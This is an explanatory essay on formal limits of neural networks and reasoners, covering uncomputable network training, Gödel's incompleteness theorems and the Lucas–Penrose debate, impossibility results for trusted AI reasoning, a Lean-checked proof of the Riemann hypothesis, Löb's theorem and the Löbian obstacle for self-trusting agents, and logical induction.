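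### Good networks that no algorithm can find

More data would reduce ignorance of birthdays. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen found problems for which a good network exists but no amount of data enables an algorithm to find it. They published the result in 2022, and an earlier version has the title *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied problems from image reconstruction. A medical scanner can save time by taking fewer measurements than the image has pixels, but then many images fit the measurements. A standard remedy is to look for an image that fits well and is simple in a precise mathematical sense. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen asked whether training could produce a network that finds this image. They let the training algorithm request the data to any finite number of digits.

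The answer depends on the accuracy required. For every whole number *K* from 3 upwards, there is a class of problems with the following properties, as set out by Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*:

| Accuracy required | What a training algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| *K* digits | No algorithm succeeds on the whole class, and no algorithm that makes random choices succeeds with a probability above one half |
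| *K* − 1 digits | Some algorithm succeeds, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need |
| *K* − 2 digits | Some algorithm succeeds with a fixed number of training examples |

A toy problem shows how a network can exist but be impossible to find. The task is to find numbers *x* and *y* such that *ax* + *by* = 1 and |*x*| + |*y*| is as small as possible, where *a* and *b* are both very close to 1. The solution is close to *x* = 1, *y* = 0 if *a* is slightly larger, and close to *x* = 0, *y* = 1 if *b* is slightly larger. In either case, some network outputs the right solution.

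Suppose the algorithm reads more and more digits of *a* and *b*, and both continue as 1.000... It cannot keep reading until they differ, because the two numbers may be exactly equal, so it must eventually stop and choose a network. But the next digit might have shown that *a* was larger, or that *b* was, and no single output is close to the solutions for both cases. A faster computer would not help, because the algorithm lacks information. The theorem of Colbrook, Antun and Hansen holds even for imaginary machines that can solve the halting problem.

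They also illustrated the limit numerically, using two kinds of network and 8,000 training examples. In a case where the theory ruled out an error below 0.1, the networks had errors of about 0.30 and 0.26. Increasing the precision of the data from about three decimal digits to about nine left these errors almost unchanged.

The University of Cambridge presented the result as showing that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations". The theorem covers only particular classes of problems and a particular level of accuracy, but it isn't limited to AI. Anyone who had the missing network could use it to solve the problem, so no other method can reliably solve the problem to that accuracy either.

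Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also prove that an algorithm can avoid this limit and compute accurate and stable networks if very different simple images never produce nearly the same measurements. In a stable network, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The toy problem does not meet this condition, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are very different but both make *ax* + *by* almost exactly 1. Common ways of taking measurements in medical scanners meet the condition with high probability.

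A stable network can still be inaccurate. Another network in the same study, trained on pictures of ellipses, was quite stable but almost entirely erased a detail of a kind missing from its training data, because its inductive bias suited little besides ellipses. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) reports a related limit for networks that sort inputs into categories. For many simple problems, training a network with a fixed architecture produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

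### Approximating an uncomputable function

In 2003 the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked, in Notebooks' *Probably Algorithmically True*, whether a network could learn to approximate a function that no program can compute. The function gives 1 for every sentence that follows from a set of axioms for arithmetic and 0 for all others.

Shalizi imagines generating random sentences, labeling each one correctly, and training larger and larger networks on them. Large enough networks can approximate essentially any function, and by statistical learning theory, with enough examples, the network that does best on them will probably do almost as well on new sentences as the best network available. The chance of a mistake on a random sentence would therefore approach zero, although every network in the sequence is computable. Shalizi calls the argument "merely an amusement" and warns that it contains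 at least one fatal error, without identifying it.

One problem is where the labels come from. A program can confirm that a sentence follows from the axioms by finding a proof, but, as with the halting problem, it generally cannot confirm that a sentence does not follow, however long it searches.

With correct labels, approximation in Shalizi's sense is possible, but it is a weak standard. A few sentences can account for most of the probability, so a finite table of the right answers for the most likely ones is enough to make errors rare. Such a table exists for any level of accuracy, and a computer can store it. But no program can produce a good enough approximation for every level of accuracy without outside help. If one could, it could be used to compute whether a particular sentence follows from the axioms, which is an uncomputable function. For example, if the sentence had a one in a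 billion chance of coming up, an approximation with an error rate below one in a billion could not be wrong about it.

"Approximate" could also mean being wrong about only finitely many sentences. No program can do this, even with correct labels, because a programmer could then add a table of corrections and get a program that is always right, which is impossible. The same argument applies to the halting problem. Or "approximate" could mean never being wrong but sometimes abstaining. A program can do this without any labels by searching for a proof for a limited time and answering only if it finds one.

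A low error rate on random sentences would be of little use to mathematicians. The conjectures they care about may be so unlikely to come up at random that a network could be wrong about all of them and still have an error rate close to zero.

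## Incompleteness and reasoners that make mistakes

Gödel's theorems show that axioms for arithmetic leave some questions that no proof from them can settle. The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent, and language models contradict themselves. The exemption claim is therefore correct that a learned system can break this assumption, but a system that contradicts itself asserts something false.

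### Gödel's two theorems

Both theorems are about a formal system, here called F, that meets three conditions:

- A program can list all of F's axioms.
- F contains enough arithmetic to confirm the result of any calculation that finishes.
- F is consistent.

According to the *first incompleteness theorem*, there is an arithmetical statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. According to the *second incompleteness theorem*, which requires slightly more arithmetic than the first, F cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's proof of the first theorem assumed a little more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

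A short proof uses a program, R, that goes through all of F's proofs one by one. If it finds a proof that R will never print 1, it prints 1 and stops. If it finds a proof that R will never print 0, it prints 0 and stops.

Suppose R finds a proof that it will never print 1. It then prints 1, and a step-by-step trace of the run gives a proof of this in F. F therefore proves both that R prints 1 and that it never does, so F is inconsistent. The same argument applies to 0. So if F is consistent, R searches forever and prints nothing.

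Then it is true that R never prints 1, but F cannot prove it. F also cannot prove that R prints 1. R prints at most one digit, so a proof that it prints 1 would lead to a proof that it never prints 0, and R would have found that proof.

F can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove the statement "if F is consistent, R never prints 1". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that R never prints 1, which no consistent F can do. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

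| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | A system without it |
|---|---|---|
| A program can list the axioms | R has to go through the proofs | With every true arithmetical statement as an axiom, nothing is undecided, but no program can list the axioms |
| F contains enough arithmetic | F has to confirm what R printed | Axioms for addition without multiplication can settle every question about addition, as Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 |
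| F is consistent | F must not prove both that R prints 1 and that it never does | An inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false |

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), John Lucas argued that the theorems limit machines but not people. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. In outline, it runs as follows:

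1. Suppose a machine could reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic. The statements it can prove would then be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can therefore see that R, the program built for F, never prints 1.
4. F cannot prove this.
5. The mathematician can thus do something the machine cannot, so no machine reproduces all of the mathematician's reasoning.

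Most critics attack the second step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already answered an argument of this kind in 1960. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, R never prints 1, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that R never prints 1, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A system that captured everything a brain does would be enormous, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it contained a contradiction. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms that he thought were laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

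Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. Penrose restricted the argument to conclusions that mathematicians would regard as beyond doubt after careful checking. But a machine can also withdraw a statement when it detects a contradiction, so correcting mistakes does not distinguish people from machines. Nor does it show that the remaining statements are consistent, or that anyone can see that they are.

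The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a simpler objection in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. This does not show that Lucas is less intelligent than other people, because a similar sentence exists for each of them.

### Turing's reply

Turing considered the problem long before Lucas, in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He imagined a critic objecting that a machine will sometimes give no answer where a mathematician would look for a new method. He replied that the machine deserved fair play and could be allowed to give occasional wrong answers, since mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed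 to make mistakes.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing accepted that every machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but he pointed out that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits. He added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them, and another machine might be cleverer than that person.

Turing was right about the logic. His argument is the best one for the exemption claim, because he identified a real assumption that a language model breaks.

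### What fallibility gains and what it costs

Even a simple program without a neural network can get the exemption. It could label any program still running after a million steps as one that never stops. If F is consistent, this label is correct for R, even though F cannot prove that R never stops. But the same rule gives the wrong answer for a program that counts to ten million and then stops.

A better rule allows corrections. The program first outputs "never stops" for every program it is given, then changes its answer to "stops" if that program stops. Its answers are eventually right for every program, although no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied such trial-and-error procedures in 1965. In general, though, nobody can tell whether the current answer is the last one. If the answer is still "never stops" after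 a billion steps, it may be right, or the program may stop later.

The drawback is clearest when a reasoner has to give a final answer. Suppose a program, like D in the halting problem proof, queries the reasoner about whether the program will stop, then does the opposite of the answer. The reasoner may now also decline to answer, in which case the program stops.

| The reasoner's reply | What the program does | Result |
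|---|---|---|
| "It will stop" | Loops forever | The reply is false |
| "It will never stop" | Stops | The reply is false |
| "I don't know" | Stops | The reply is not false, but the reasoner has missed the answer |
| No reply, ever | Waits forever | There is no answer |

A chatbot with a limit on the length of its replies always finishes, so it can only be wrong or abstain. Sampling its words doesn't get around this, even though the chatbot may then give the program one answer and the user another. If it has any chance of saying "it will stop", the program has some chance of looping forever, so the claim that the program is certain to stop is false.

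### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn this situation into a theorem about AI systems. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but any answer that it has a non-zero chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
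- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan first use a program like the one in the table to sketch the proof for a system that makes no random choices and always finishes. An accurate system cannot answer that the program will stop, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore receives some other answer and stops. People who trust the system can follow this argument and conclude that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer.

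The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may never finish. Its program does not call the system. Instead, it receives a program P and a *trace*, a complete record of one possible run of the system on P, and takes the following steps:

1. It checks that every step in the trace is one the system could have taken. If not, it stops.
2. If the trace does not end with the verdict that P stops on every input, it stops.
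3. If the trace does end with that verdict, it runs P on the same pair of inputs and outputs the result with "Not" in front.

If the system is accurate, P stops in step 3, so this program stops on every input. Suppose some possible run of the system gives the verdict that it does. Given its own text and the trace of that run, the program would have to output its own output with "Not" in front. No finite output can satisfy this, so the program would never stop, and the verdict would be false. An accurate system therefore cannot give this verdict in any possible run.

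The result also holds for questions about a finite number of steps. Suppose a program runs the system to predict whether the program will still be running after a trillion steps, stops if the system outputs "yes", and otherwise runs forever. If the system outputs "yes" early, the program stops early and the answer is wrong. An accurate system therefore has to output "I don't know" unless it takes almost a trillion steps itself. Someone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running, because only a "yes" could stop it in time, and that "yes" would be false.

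Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through a network, and for checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. The last result assumes that the checking system always finishes and does not enter such a state itself. A similar limit holds even if accuracy is relaxed to a rough form of calibration, in which the share of runs that answer "halts" may differ from the true probability by up to 0.25. For every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent but on which the system always abstains.

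Developers could train a new version of the system to recognise the troublesome program, but the same construction then produces another such program for the new version.

The theorem is closer to Whiteley's sentence than to a victory for people over machines. People prove that the program stops by assuming that the system is accurate. The system can prove the same conditional statement, "if this system is accurate, the program stops", but it cannot add the assumption and announce the conclusion. A second machine that assumes the first is accurate can announce it as easily as a person can. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to show that human reasoning is superior. If the first system is inaccurate, the conclusion may be false. When that system wrongly outputs "it will stop", the output sends the program into a loop, and everyone who relied on the system's accuracy is wrong too.

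The definitions are also much stricter than ordinary usage. People call a doctor accurate even if she is occasionally wrong, and they would call a machine's reasoning human-level if it did about as well as people on a wide range of problems. Under the formal definition, failing on a single contrived program is enough to disqualify the machine. A language model that samples from its full list of possible next words gives every false answer some tiny probability, so it is not accurate in the formal sense and the theorem does not apply to it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

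### Different descriptions of the same problem

A system that always answers must get some halting questions wrong. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) found that errors can be unavoidable even on problems that some program always solves correctly. These errors arise when the same problem can be described in many ways.

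In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, and the task is to minimize the total treatment time. If the first treatment delivers 1/10 per second and the second delivers 1/2, the answer is to use only the second, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of splitting the dose between them takes the same time.

Each rate can be a fraction or a program that calculates the number to any requested accuracy. A program that outputs 0.5 every time describes 1/2, and so does one that outputs 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. *Consistent reasoning* here means answering a problem correctly however it is described.

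Suppose the two rates are both 1/2 in one problem in a collection and differ in all the others. If each problem has only one permitted description, a program can always answer correctly. It stores the description of the tie together with an answer. For every other description, it calculates more and more digits of both rates until they differ, then chooses the faster treatment.

If every description is permitted, no finite table can list all the descriptions of the tie. As in the toy problem about finding a network, reading more digits may never settle whether the two numbers are equal. Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI that accepts every description and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

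A simplified version of their construction shows why. The programs that describe the two rates contain a copy of the AI. They output 0.5000... while they run the AI on the question that contains them. If the AI answers that the patient should have only the first treatment, the programs lower the first rate by an amount too small to affect the digits they have already given, so the right answer is to use only the second treatment. If the AI gives any other answer, they lower the second rate instead, and the right answer is to use only the first. The AI can avoid the error only by not answering.

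Bastounis and colleagues also prove several further results about such problems:

- Checking whether the AI's answer is right is harder than solving the problem, even for a checker that has a correct solution. A problem may have several solutions, and the checker may have a different one. A checker that makes random choices cannot guarantee a probability of success above one half on every input.
- Sometimes an AI can give a correct answer but no AI can prove that it is correct.
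- A trustworthy AI exists if it may give up. It works for a set time and then either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". Given long enough, it solves every problem in the collection that has only one solution.

A correct answer can lack a proof, as program R shows. Suppose the first treatment's rate is 1/2, or slightly less if R prints 1, and the second's is 1/2, or slightly less if R prints 0. If F is consistent, R prints nothing, so the rates are equal and "use only the first treatment" is a correct answer. But to prove that answer correct, F would have to prove that R never prints 1, and to prove the same for "use only the second treatment", it would have to prove that R never prints 0.

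These limits are real, but some of the conclusions Bastounis and colleagues draw from them are too strong. They write that an AGI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers. They prove only that no checker can do better than one half on *every* input. A checker could still be right on 99.9 per cent of the questions people ask.

Ordinary rewording does not cause the problem either. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that asks in two ways whether Lisa, who is 179 cm tall, is taller than John, who is 178 cm. A program that interprets both versions correctly only has to compare two whole numbers. The questions that are certain to cause errors contain the code that the AI uses for arithmetic, plus up to about 3,300 characters if the code is in the programming language MATLAB. If a language model with a trillion 16-bit weights uses all of them for arithmetic, such a question is about two terabytes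 long. Bastounis and colleagues expect shorter questions to cause errors too, because an AI may use only a small part of its code for arithmetic.

They argue that an AGI may not refuse long questions, because a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string of any length. But people can answer that question without reading the whole string, so it doesn't show that anyone could work through two terabytes of code. The error in the treatment example would also do no harm. If the programs have output twelve correct digits before the AI answers, the wrong treatment takes only a few trillionths of a second too long.

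### A fallible network with a strict checker

Proof checkers do fit the strict definitions, because they are supposed never to accept an invalid proof. Mathematicians rely on them for that reason. A language model can search for a proof by any means, including guessing, but the result counts as proved only if a checker accepts it.

This combination settled the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by comparing the primes with a random model in which each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln *x*. The model predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two counts never grows much faster than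 the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its language model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had improved a result on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more than people have ever written.

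Alpöge gave Claude a great deal of guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the results OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt each. Claude needed less help with Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a human proof. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own and produced a complete Lean version in 11 days.

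The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Volunteers had checked that:

1. the formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis;
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors;
3. the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement;
4. several independently written checkers accept the proof.

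Someone could also cheat by adding a convenient axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

None of these checks requires the language model to be reliable, and such models make mistakes in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. Aaronson wrote on 20 November that nobody had yet had to withdraw an AI result that came with a Lean proof. Proofs by people need checking too. Torres reports that Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

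A checker is itself a program and can contain mistakes. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a programming error, since corrected, that allowed Lean to accept a false proof. Such errors led Breitner to create a new checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

This proof of reliability runs into Gödel's second theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that it assumes the consistency of a form of set theory. Lean checked the proof, and without some such assumption Lean's logic would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. A stronger system can vouch for a weaker one, however. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that part of Lean's logic can prove the consistency of ZF, a standard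 set of axioms for set theory. But Lean's full logic then needs something stronger still to vouch for it. (Löb's theorem places a related limit on how far a system can trust its own proofs.)

Logicians know quite precisely what Lean can prove. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that it proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as an extension of ZFC (ZF with one more axiom). The extension assumes that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

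A language model paired with Lean therefore inherits Lean's incompleteness. If F is Lean's logic and F is consistent, no model can get the checker to accept a proof that R prints 1 or a proof that it doesn't. The model can still write "R never prints 1", and people who trust Lean would agree, but without a Lean proof. Mathematicians can add an axiom that settles this question, but the stronger system will have its own R.

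Incompleteness did not prevent the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could have known in advance that it wouldn't. Like Goldbach's conjecture, the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never stops. The claim that R never prints 1 has the same form, so the hypothesis could also have been true but unprovable from the accepted axioms. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statements are true but unprovable from those axioms, but it does not show which famous open problems, if any, are among them.

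Some famous problems cannot be settled using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The first of the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900 was the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed, in work completed in 1963, that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it if ZFC is consistent. Adding inaccessible cardinals does not settle it either, so a language model that works with Lean cannot settle it without a new axiom.

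## Whether probability lets a reasoner trust itself

If a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency, a machine that reasons with such a system cannot prove that its conclusions are reliable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wondered what this would mean for an AI that rewrites itself or builds successors. Some hoped that a reasoner could escape the problem by assigning probabilities to statements instead of proving them. Their work is an unusually detailed mathematical test of one form of the claim that neural and probabilistic systems escape formal limits.

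### Löb's theorem

Anyone who relies on a formal system F assumes that if F proves a statement, the statement is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this assumption F can prove for itself. For any statement S:

*If F proves "if F proves S, then S", then F proves S.*

By Löb's theorem, F can prove "if F proves S, then S" only when it can also prove S. For example, suppose S is the false statement "17 × 6 = 112". If F is consistent, it never proves S, so the sentence "if F proves that 17 × 6 = 112, then 17 × 6 = 112" is true. But F cannot prove that sentence, because it would then also prove that 17 × 6 is 112.

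The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if F proves L, then S". It assumes that F proves "if F proves S, then S".

1. If F proves L, it can also check that proof, so it proves "F proves L". Together with L, this gives S. So if F proves L, it proves S.
2. F can reproduce step 1, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves S".
3. Combining this with the assumption, F proves "if F proves L, then S".
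4. That sentence is L, so F proves L.
5. By step 1, F proves S.

### An agent that wants to build a copy of itself

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out a consequence for agents that act only on proofs, now known as the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose a program controls a dam whose gate has 1,000 settings. It chooses a setting only after finding a proof in F that the setting is safe, meaning that it will not flood the valley. The program could hand over to a copy of itself on a faster computer, but it applies the same rule to that decision, so it first needs a proof that the copy will not flood the valley. The natural argument has three lines:

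1. The copy chooses a setting only if F proves that the setting is safe.
2. If F proves that a setting is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore the copy chooses only safe settings.

The program can prove line 1 by reading the copy's code. Löb's theorem applies to line 2, so for each setting, F can prove line 2 only if it can prove that the setting is safe. Suppose F proves that setting 700 would cause a flood. To prove line 2 for that setting, F would have to prove that it never proves setting 700 safe, which would establish its own consistency. The argument therefore fails, and the program has no grounds for approving a copy that follows exactly its own rule. It could approve a copy that uses only settings it has already proved safe, but the purpose of the faster computer was to find new ones.

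Adding an axiom lets a program approve only a limited number of successors. If the program uses F plus the axiom "whatever F proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses F alone, but that successor cannot approve another one that uses F. A program with ten such axioms, each covering the system built so far, can start a line of ten successors, each with a weaker system than the one before. An axiom stating that whatever the whole system proves is true, including what it proves using that axiom, would make the system inconsistent.

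This restriction stops agents from accepting a theorem merely because an earlier agent with the same rules accepted it. Otherwise, an endless chain of agents could all accept a falsehood that none of them had proved.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver explains that self-modification is especially hard because an agent must approve in advance every verdict its successor might reach, not just accept a verdict on one action. Weaver also describes two constructions, from earlier work, of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. The obstacle therefore rules out the simplest design for a self-approving agent, but not every design.

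*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. It describes the general goal as enabling an agent to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently, without predicting exactly what that self will do. An agent that could predict its successor's every move would not need a smarter successor.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers often describe agents with standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which, for example, an agent who knows something also knows that she knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

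### Probabilities about probabilities

Truth raises a similar difficulty. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. With such a formula, one could write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false.

In a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. They looked for a way to assign probabilities to all the statements of a language, including statements about those same probabilities. If P(S) is the probability of S, their *reflection principle* requires the following for all fractions *a* and *b*:

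*If a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.*

A system that gives S a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small tolerance takes care of liar-type sentences. Let X be the sentence "P(X) < 0.5".

- If P(X) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(X) is between 0.3 and 0.5. It would then be certain that X is true, so P(X) would be 1.
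- If P(X) were 0.6, the system would be certain that P(X) is between 0.5 and 0.7. It would then be certain that X is false, so P(X) would be 0.
- If P(X) is exactly 0.5, neither argument works, because every interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides of it.

The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. If the system also had to know its probabilities exactly, 0.5 would fail too, because the system would be certain that P(X) is not below 0.5 and therefore that X is false.

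Even a much weaker demand for exactness leads to contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that a reasoner who is certain of something is also certain of being certain. Let Y be the sentence "P(Y) is not 1". If P(Y) were 1, the system would be certain of Y and also certain that P(Y) is 1, which makes Y false. It cannot be certain of both, so P(Y) is not 1. This proves Y, but the system is certain of whatever it proves, so P(Y) is 1 after all.

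Under the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, P(Y) is 1 and there is no contradiction, but the system is certain of Y even though Y is false. The error is as small as it can be, since for any fraction less than 1, such as 0.999999, the system is also certain that P(Y) is above it.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that probabilities of this kind exist, but no program can calculate them. If one could, it could go through all arithmetical statements in order, accepting each statement or its negation, whichever was still clearly possible given its earlier choices. The accepted statements would form a consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

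Probability also doesn't get around Tarski's theorem for a system that is certain of every arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no arithmetical formula can define such a system's probabilities. If one did, "has a probability above one half" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

### Which probabilistic versions of Löb's theorem survive

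Stuart Armstrong examined what happens to Löb's theorem when high confidence replaces proof. In the new version, a system that proves "if I am at least 99 per cent confident of S, then S" would also prove S.

The old proof breaks down when the system checks itself. A system that has proved L can prove that it has done so. But a system that is 99 per cent confident of L can be sure only that its confidence is above, say, 98.999 per cent. Suppose L is now the sentence "if I am at least 99 per cent confident of L, then S". Because each self-check loses a little precision, the argument shows only that S holds if the system's confidence in L is at least, say, 99.001 per cent. This is slightly weaker than L, so the proof cannot go on to step 4. The gap can be arbitrarily small, but the proof would go through if it were zero.

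Armstrong also found a counterexample, so this version cannot be proved another way. Let S again be "17 × 6 = 112". The system disproves S, and if it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that its confidence in S is below 99 per cent. It therefore proves "if I am at least 99 per cent confident of S, then S", because the condition is false, but it does not prove S. An ordinary proof system cannot prove the corresponding statement, "if I can prove S, then S", even though it can disprove S.

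One version might survive, in which the system proves "if S has any probability above zero, then S". Armstrong thought this version harmless because almost every statement has a probability above zero, so a system that can prove that implication has very strong grounds for S.

The failure of Löb's theorem removes a barrier to self-trust, but it does not justify that trust or provide a program that a machine could run.

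### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides a program. It addresses a gap in standard probability theory, which requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it already knows. Nobody reasons like this about hard calculations. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π. The digit has a definite value, but anyone who cannot compute it will give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth.

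Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process proves theorems one after another. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents after the statement was proved, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents each time. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices prevent any trading strategy computable in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

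The traders' pressure makes the prices reflect patterns long before there are proofs of them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to produce each output than the last. A trader could profit from any lasting doubt that the next output will be one of these three, so the reasoner comes to expect one of them before anyone can finish running the program.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines all the efficient strategies into one giant trader, limiting each strategy's losses and giving less weight to strategies later on the list. On each day *n*, it looks for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain never reaches a dollar. If any single strategy could make unlimited profits, the giant trader could too, so no strategy can.

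Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond gradually to a change in price. An example is the sentence "on day *n*, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". Traders want to buy shares in it when the price is below 80 cents, because each share then pays $1, and to sell when the price is higher, because the shares are then worthless. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable. Because they respond gradually, there is a stable price, and it approaches 80 cents over time.

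### What a logical inductor believes about itself

*Logical Induction* proves a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the reasoner learned that it would later give S a probability above 95 per cent, it would now give S a probability of at least about 95 per cent. The theorem itself has this form:

E[S × I] ≥ *p* × E[I], up to an error that shrinks to zero over time

Here E is the reasoner's present expectation, and S counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. I is 1 if the later probability of S is clearly above *p*, 0 if it is not above *p*, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above *p*. Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will later be clearly more than 95 per cent sure of S. It must then give a probability of at least about 19 per cent to both this happening and S being true.

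The gradual threshold is necessary. If S is "my later probability for S will be below one half", then learning that the later probability will be exactly one half shows that S is false. The reasoner should then reject S instead of adopting its later probability, and it does. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, explains that a strong deductive reasoner that fully trusts its own proofs is inconsistent, whereas a logical inductor has only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs.

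In the dam example, this would replace line 2 of the argument. The program could not prove that every setting it later proves safe is actually safe. But if it learned that it would later be 99 per cent sure that setting 412 is safe, it could already treat that setting as about 99 per cent likely to be safe, without contradiction.

Gödel's second theorem still limits what a logical inductor can come to believe. An inductor that learns from F comes to expect no contradiction in proofs of any length that a program can specify, including lengths far beyond what it could check, but its probability for "F is consistent" never approaches 1. The program R searches F's proofs and prints a digit only if F is inconsistent, so the inductor becomes nearly sure that R will print nothing in its first million steps, or its first 10<sup>100</sup>, but never becomes nearly sure that R will print nothing at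 all.

### What holds only in the limit, and the cost

Nearly all these guarantees are about what happens eventually. A reasoner could assign absurd probabilities for the first million days and still be a logical inductor if its probabilities were good afterwards. So the theorem about self-trust does not guarantee that, on any particular day, the program at the dam is right to trust itself about setting 412.

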